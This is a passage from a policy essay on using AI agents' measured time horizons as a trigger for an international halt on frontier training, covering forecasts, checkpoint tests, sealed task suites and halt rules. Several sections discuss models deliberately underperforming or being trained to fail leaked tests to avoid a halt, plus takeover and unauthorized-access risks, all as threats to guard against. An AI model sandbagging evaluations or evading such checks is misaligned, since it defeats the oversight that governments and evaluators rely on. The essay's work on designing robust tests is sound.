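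Particular skills do not improve predictably, even where pretraining does. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They found that each successive calculation used to turn a model's raw probabilities into a test score weakens the link with the model's scale. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and stresses that nobody could have known this in advance. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

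### Predicting from a general index

A forecaster can convert a model's score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, into a time horizon by comparing it with an older model's score. The forecaster divides the difference in scores by the number of points that correspond to one doubling of the horizon, then doubles the older model's horizon that many times.

Naam's rule of five index points per doubling of the 80% horizon is firmer than Epoch AI's own claim. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points appeared to match roughly one doubling, and it does not specify a success rate. It also warns that although the index is linear by design, other quantities need not change linearly with it.

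The number of points per doubling does not look stable. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores 142.7 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee gives their horizons as 40 minutes and about three hours, so 7.3 points correspond to 2.2 doublings, or 3.4 points per doubling. Epoch AI also found that the index's growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, while the growth of METR's horizons sped up by only 40% in October 2024. If both figures are right, the number of points per doubling rose by about a third.

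The forecast for Astra starts from GPT-5's score and adds points at Epoch AI's rate of 14 a year, which comes to 15.2 points over 13 months. At five points per doubling, the horizon doubles three times and reaches 29 hours.

| Growth of the index | Points per doubling | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 5 | 29 hours |
| 14 points a year | 3.4 | 80 hours |
| 16.4 points a year (OpenAI's internal version) | 5 | 42 hours |

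The standard forecast is about a quarter below METR's figure, a gap of less than two months of progress. That is a good result but a lucky one, because changing the task suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The forecast in the last row is the closest, but OpenAI could calculate the rate it uses only after training the models.

The 80% version does worse. It projects an increase from GPT-5's 25 minutes to 3.4 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview was already at three to four hours in the spring.

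Before training, the index method is a trend forecast with one more uncertain step. It is more useful once a model exists, because testers can run ordinary benchmarks faster than tasks that take people weeks. The result is still rough, since Epoch AI's 90% interval is five points wide for o1-mini, equivalent to a doubling of the time horizon, and 2.8 points wide for o1, a factor of 1.5. A treaty would also have to freeze one edition of the index, because Epoch AI says it may revise the scale.

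### Testing partly trained versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Testers could measure the horizon of a checkpoint at set intervals and estimate where the run will end. If the relation found by Whitfill and colleagues held within a single run, a model on course for a 40-hour horizon would pass through these levels:

| Share of planned compute used | Horizon at that point |
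|---|---|
| 10% | 14 hours |
| 25% | 21 hours |
| 50% | 29 hours |
| 75% | 35 hours |
| 100% | 40 hours |

A checkpoint whose horizon is above the figure for its stage would be a reason to stop or shorten the run. The forecast also improves as the run goes on, because less of the run remains to predict. At half the planned compute, the horizon is expected to rise only another 37%.

The table is only a starting point for a rule, because Whitfill and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes rather than stages of one training run. A checkpoint taken straight from pretraining also cannot work as an agent. Testers would first have to give each one brief further training, and if that training were weak, they would underestimate the horizon. No comparable curve exists for reinforcement learning, which may add most of the ability, so tests should be more frequent in that phase.

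Testing takes time as well. If a 100-day run stopped for a two-week measurement at each of four checkpoints, it would last 156 days, leaving expensive chips idle during each pause. If training continued during the tests, the result for the day-50 checkpoint would arrive on day 64, when the horizon would be about 12% longer. Allowing a margin of that size would usually cost less than pausing.

Testers could check the loss far more often than the time horizon, because measuring it requires no scaffold and no human completion times. Pachocki proposes a stop-and-test rule based on perplexity and other measures instead of the time horizon. Developers would not cross common limits on these measures until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him asking for a standard that sets a first limit and states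 what developers must achieve "before going beyond it".

Mint's *Explained* lists several gaps in the measure, drawn from Pachocki's post. Companies use different data, the loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't register gains from reasoning. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, and near that floor a small drop may mean a large gain in ability. The problem of different data looks solvable. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and the two figures are comparable because both models split text into tokens the same way.

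Time horizons grew 90-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so testers can't convert a loss into hours. They could still use the loss as a warning, and run the next full test sooner if the loss at some checkpoint were well below the developer's own projection.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The forecasts for Astra ran from 14 to 80 hours. Suppose that 95% of forecasts fall within a factor of three of the later measurement, and that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. With a 40-hour cutoff, the forecast then translates into these chances:

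| Forecast | Chance that the finished model exceeds 40 hours |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5% |
| 20 hours | 11% |
| 30 hours | 30% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 60 hours | 77% |

If regulators cleared every run with a forecast under 40 hours, they would accept a 30% risk that a model forecast at 30 hours would exceed that cutoff. If they allowed only a 5% risk, they would refuse every run forecast above 16 hours, which would set developers back by almost five months of progress. They would then refuse a run forecast at 20 hours, even though it had an 89% chance of staying under the cutoff.

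Evaluators can measure a model that regulators cleared and find that it is too strong, but a refused model is never built. A refused state can therefore always claim that its model would have stayed below the cutoff, and nobody can show otherwise. The parties also could not learn from their record how often they refuse models wrongly. Even mistakes in clearing models are hard to confirm, because METR's confidence interval for a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to contain almost any sensible forecast.

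For parties that fear loss of control, wrongly clearing a training run is a worse error than wrongly refusing one. Once the model is trained, thieves can copy its weights, and the developer, having spent its money, will press to use it. Wrongly refusing a run deprives a state of a product, and perhaps of its position against a rival whose forecast happened to be more favorable.

### Licensing, testing and compute limits

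Under a licensing rule, a developer would submit its training plans, and regulators would approve or refuse the run based on a forecast of the model's horizon. This is the only one of the three rules that could use a predicted horizon to stop a dangerous model before training begins. But regulators would depend on the developer for the most important information, such as its new algorithms and reinforcement learning plans, which it has reason to understate and to keep from rivals.

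A compute limit derived from a horizon is easier to check, because inspectors can count operations. Suppose the cutoff is 160 hours and the best existing model has a horizon of 40. With γ at 0.45, a model trained by the same methods would need about 21 times as much compute to reach the cutoff, so that would be the limit. Better algorithms lower this figure every year. After one year of 3.5-fold progress, the limit would have to fall to about six times the existing model's compute. At the two ends of the interval Whitfill and colleagues give for algorithmic progress, it would be 11 times or 0.6 times. In the last case, a developer could cross the cutoff with less compute than the existing model used.

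The parties would have to halve such a limit about every seven months, and they would also need the existing model's compute figure, which companies often keep secret. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues avoid the conversion by setting fixed limits well below the frontier.

Stop-and-test intervals rely least on prediction, and they look like the best binding rule for runs near the frontier. Each test replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, and stopping a failed run at a quarter of its planned compute wastes much less money than finishing a model that nobody may use. The rule could cover all runs above a compute threshold, set low enough to allow for the upper estimate of algorithmic progress. The forecast would then only determine when the first test happens. A run with a forecast horizon of 16 hours might have its first full test after using half its planned compute, and a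 run with a forecast of 30 hours after using a tenth. The parties would need to agree beforehand whether a developer whose run fails may keep the last checkpoint that passed, since the developer could secretly resume training from it.

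## Who measures, and what follows when the cutoff is crossed

Governments that agreed on every technical detail of a test could still disagree about whose staff should run it and whether a result over the cutoff obliges anyone to stop.

### Three possible measurers

A developer can test its own model with full access and without sharing secrets with outsiders, but the company with the most to lose from a halt would then decide whether to halt. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety rules. Before GPT-5.5's release, outside evaluators tested its biological and cyber abilities and its tendency to underperform on purpose, but not its ability to improve AI. METR did assess that ability for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor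 releases a comparable model without them, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

An independent evaluator has less to lose, but it depends on the companies it evaluates. Mother Jones reports that evaluators such as METR get access at the companies' discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, though it could presumably withdraw this. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time of its 11-week study there, but one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the study and declined it. METR's updated policy would require anyone in that position to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

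METR sees its non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI as a useful way to try out third-party evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. A treaty would need formal oversight so that no company could block a finding. SB 813, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would set up a process for designating qualified independent assessors. Even if METR were designated, it would be an American organization, and China would have to let it test Chinese models.

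The treaty would give an international body a right of access. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) describes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities in dozens of countries. The agency would have to hire inspectors from states that want one another's secrets, and equip secure sites, before it could run its first test. Scher also points out that American and Soviet arms treaties worked without a third-party body.

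| Measurer | Access | Secrecy | Speed | Trust between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Secrets stay in the company | Fastest | None |
| Independent evaluator | What the company allows | Non-disclosure agreement and company review | One to two weeks with a working suite | Low if it is based in one of the rival states |
| International body | A treaty right | Inspectors could pass secrets to their governments | Slow until it has staff and sites | Highest, if both sides staff it |

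Pairing national teams looks better than any of these alone. American and Chinese testers would run the same suite side by side at the developer's site, so each government would have a result from its own people. A small international office would keep the tasks. National testing bodies would first need the staff and legal powers for this work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law, would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure AI's self-improvement. A commentator at the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint presents as a list obligations that must be met in sequence, with prerequisites it does not state.

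### Who may see the tasks

Governments will want to inspect the tasks used to decide whether the cutoff has been crossed, to check that the estimates of how long humans take are realistic and that the tasks don't favor a rival's models. But any task an official reads can reach developers in that official's country.

If the test tasks leak, a developer near the cutoff could train its model to fail them and avoid triggering a halt. If the treaty halts everyone once any model crosses the cutoff, a state whose companies are behind could train a mediocre model to pass the leaked tasks, causing a false alarm that stops the leader.

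One remedy is to seal the tasks until after the test. The task writers would first publish each task's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. After the test they would reveal the task, and the other side could confirm that it matched the fingerprint and check that it was fair. Nobody could use a revealed task again, so each round would need a new suite. Timing humans on a suite of ten tasks at each of four lengths from 20 to 160 hours costs about $1.35 million, so two rounds a year would cost about $2.7 million. The weakness is that states would argue about fairness after the test, when they already knew which tasks they wanted to discredit.

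Joint authorship would reduce those arguments. Each side would write half the tasks and time its own professionals on all of them, which would also answer Witkin's complaint that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of its peers. A state could still leak its half to its developers so they could train a model to fail those tasks. If a model did much worse on its own side's half, while older models did equally well on both, this had probably happened. With 20 tasks in each half, only a large gap would stand out.

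The parties could also let inspectors open a random sample of the tasks. Suppose the parties build a bank of 120 tasks, 30 at each length, and spend about $4 million timing people on them. Inspectors open ten tasks of each length, chosen at random, and the parties retire those 40. The other 80 are enough for two rounds of tests. If 12 of the 120 tasks were faulty or biased, the inspectors would have a 99% chance of opening at least one of them. The chance would be 71% with three bad tasks and 33% with one.

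A lottery is therefore good at exposing widespread bias but poor at finding a few bad tasks, and a few long tasks can determine a strong model's horizon. The three remedies work best together, with both sides writing the tasks, sealing them, and drawing lots to choose which to inspect and which to use.

### Changing the suite without changing the verdict

METR revises its task suite whenever its staff think they can improve it, as they did in January and November 2026. This discretion suits research, but under a treaty it would let testers start or end a halt by changing the suite.

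In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues give control of the agreement to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. They require few parties for an amendment so that the council can respond quickly, and they let it change the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A horizon treaty could similarly let only the council change the cutoff, the formula or the mix of tasks, while technical staff from both sides could jointly repair a broken task.

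Suppose the cutoff is 40 hours and the best model's measured horizon is 30. A new suite then raises that measurement by 55%, as TH1.1 did for GPT-5, to 46.5 hours. This would trigger a halt although nobody had trained anything. The parties could adjust the cutoff using older models measured on both suites. METR measured GPT-5 and three Claude models (3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5) on both, and the median change was 14%. That would move the cutoff to 45.6 hours, which the model would still exceed by about an hour.

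A transition rule would catch such cases. For one round, testers would use both the old and new suites, each with its own cutoff. A new halt would begin only if a model was over the cutoff on both, and an existing halt would end only if every model was under on both. This makes a missed halt somewhat more likely during the transition. The rule also fails if the old suite is already saturated, because a strong model's result on it means little, so the parties would have to revise the suite before then.

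### An automatic halt or a decision

Under an automatic trigger, a result over the cutoff requires the parties to stop without a vote. The argument for this is that people find reasons to continue once the cutoff is crossed. Anthropic crossed its own limit on research acceleration in November and announced no measures in response.

The argument against an automatic halt is that few governments would stop a major industry over a result as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. They could instead agree to vote on whether to halt when a result exceeds the cutoff. The voting rule would then matter more than the measurement. In a council of two, the state that is ahead could block a halt if halting required both votes, and the state that is behind could stop its rival if continuing required both.

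One compromise is for the halt to start automatically and lapse after 60 days unless a second test confirms the result. A false alarm would stop training for two months. If the parties instead deliberated for 60 days before halting, the longest agent time horizon would grow by nearly half in that period, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months.

### The panel proposal

The research group Forethought has published a sketch of a plan for the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Its author calls it a work in progress. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed the threshold, using benchmarks set in advance only as guidelines. These benchmarks could include AI tests, investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators.

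The threshold should come before AI takeover becomes a serious risk, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer put pressure on it by withholding equipment or threatening to steal its models. It should also come late enough for politicians to see the intelligence explosion approaching and for AI to be able to help them deliberate.

The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel's declaration, and would hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not, for example, steal model weights. The United States would probably still have the final say, as it largely did over the text of the United Nations Charter. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in the oceans and in space, the protection of democracy once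 machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

Forethought's author argues that a declared threshold turns a gradual process into an event that politicians and the public can respond to. The pause would also come when extra time to think is most valuable. The United States could pause for a month and keep its lead if that lead is much longer than a month, and the delegates could extend the pause. AI researchers could enforce the plan by pledging to stop work once the threshold is crossed unless the United States keeps its promise.

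The author also answers several objections. One is that the League of Nations and the United Nations have been weak, to which the author replies that narrower agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention, have done better. Another is that the leading country would rather keep going. The author replies that pausing lowers the risk that rivals will steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack. The plan would not help if AI took off within days or weeks, but the author thinks this is very unlikely. The author considers immediate regulation of each issue the strongest alternative, but argues that it would give up AI's help with the drafting and a clearer view of what is coming.

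A commenter on the forum worries that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The commenter also fears that everyone might wait for a moment that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually.

A panel could recognize that a horizon had jumped because of a bad task, which no automatic rule can do. But the sketch does not say who appoints the experts, and it binds only the United States. In a treaty between rivals, a panel split along national lines would bring back the veto. A halt agreement could limit the panel to deciding whether the measurement was sound and give it two weeks to answer. The parties would have agreed in advance whether a sound result should stop training.

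### Steps before a halt

Developers already use graded rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. A treaty could have four steps, as in the table's example for parties that fear a one-year horizon and need three months to stop. The dates assume that the longest horizon today is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

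| Step | 50% horizon | Reached in about | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 100 hours | 5 months | The developer's government tells the other parties about the model and its result |
| Inspect | 200 hours | 8 months | The parties declare their chips, admit inspectors and test partly trained models |
| Pause | 550 hours | 14 months | Frontier training stops for 60 days while a second team repeats the test |
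| Halt | 1,100 hours | 17 months | Training above the agreed limits stops until the parties lift the halt |

The parties could accept weaker evidence for the early steps. A mistaken notice does almost no harm, so a 10% chance that a model's time horizon is over 100 hours could be enough to send one.

A pause has to cover a company's chips as well as its most dangerous model. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

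Notification is the only step the American and Chinese governments have begun to build anything for. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September on a dialogue that would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Each describes a channel for reporting incidents and talks about risks and benefits, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Neither quoted statement mentions a time horizon or any other capability threshold.

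The most recent news came on 11 November from the Russian state agency Sputnik. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could lead to the joint measurements a horizon trigger needs.

Experts expect little more than notification for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other of them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to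 the most that relations between the two countries allow. Adding a 100-hour time horizon to the list of reportable events would require much less of the two governments than a halt.

### Lifting a halt

The parties should lift a halt at once if a repeat test shows a false alarm. In every other case, they need a condition other than the time-horizon cutoff for ending it. Existing models keep their abilities while training is stopped, and better scaffolds may even lengthen their horizons, so only a new test or a revised suite could bring a result back under the cutoff.

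Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. Forethought's pause would end after a month unless the delegates extend it. An expiry date reassures states that fear a permanent ban, but then any state that wants to resume training only has to block the renewal.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity limits that developers could exceed once safety research reached a milestone. OpenAI's November post gives an example of such a milestone, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A treaty would have to settle these points before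 the halt began, since a state behind in AI would have little reason to agree to them afterward.

### Rival triggers

The nearest thing to a published horizon trigger is a rule for one company, described in the forum post about OpenAI's red line. OpenAI's framework reaches its "Critical" level for self-improvement if AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if AI cuts the time for a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Taking "several" to mean six months, the post estimates that about three years' worth of progress would occur before the rule took effect. It adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, and that the best-measured trend in algorithms has a threefold margin of error.

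The post would replace this with a halt once an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has crossed two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive. The author also expected to have about two years to prepare. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would cross the cutoff in about 11 months. If the parties then took a year to stop, the horizon would be about 20 months by then.

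| Trigger | Source of the evidence | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | Tests that outsiders can run | Once there is a model or a checkpoint | Noise, and dependence on the suite |
| Speed-up of AI research | A company's internal records | Months after the speed-up begins | No agreed baseline |
| Limit on computing for AI research | Chip monitoring | Before and during the research | Hard to tell research from other use |
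| Perplexity | A company's test data | During training | Misses gains made after pretraining |
| Published indicators | The company's own reports | As often as the law requires | Obliges nobody to stop |

A limit on research computing is appealing because inspectors can count chips without having to judge what a model can do. But the feared feedback loop runs partly on inference, the computing that existing models use when they work. Scher describes capping the communication between groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient but barely affect inference. Under such a cap, thousands of agents could still design algorithms. Inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, and companies would resist showing them.

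Perplexity, the measure behind Pachocki's proposal, has the most support inside the industry. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a natural metric to track and set limits around, while Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named one. Anthropic may be unable to publish comparable figures before 14 December because of the rules that follow its stock-market listing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

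OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publish indicators of self-improvement. In its November report, the company says that publishing its own indicators should not be read as an intention to pursue full self-improvement. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, goes further on the company's behalf and asks governments for common measures and shared safety bars that determine when development should slow or stop, but he gives no numbers.

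Reporting would help enforce a horizon treaty, though it would not stop a training run. If a company's published success rates on week-long tasks rose quickly while its measured horizon stayed just under the cutoff, testers would have reason to check whether the company had trained its model to fail their tests.

### Untested and undeclared models

The easiest way to stay under a cutoff is to avoid the test. A developer could keep a strong model for internal use, describe it as an experiment or postpone testing it until a better model was ready. The natural remedy is to treat any model above an agreed amount of training compute as over the cutoff until somebody tests it.

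That remedy would backfire if one model over the cutoff triggered a halt for everyone, because a state that was behind could stop its rivals by refusing to have its own model tested. Only the party that refuses should face a penalty, such as having to suspend its training and its use of the model. A rival's inspectors might also abuse the rule by delaying a test to keep a model off the market. A deadline would deal with both problems. If the developer caused the delay, the model would count as over the cutoff, and if the testers caused it, the model would be provisionally cleared.

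Undeclared models are harder to deal with. Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centers fairly easily, because one H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home and a site with 50,000 uses about as much as a sizable town. He is much less sure about small sites and hopes that reporting laws, domestic police and whistleblowers would reveal most of them. If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea Scher takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

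Inspectors who arrive after training ends may find the chips but not the model, which fits on storage devices small enough to carry in a bag. A treaty would therefore rely on records of chip use to show that somebody had trained an undeclared model. Without the model, testers could not measure its time horizon, and the parties would have to decide from those records alone.
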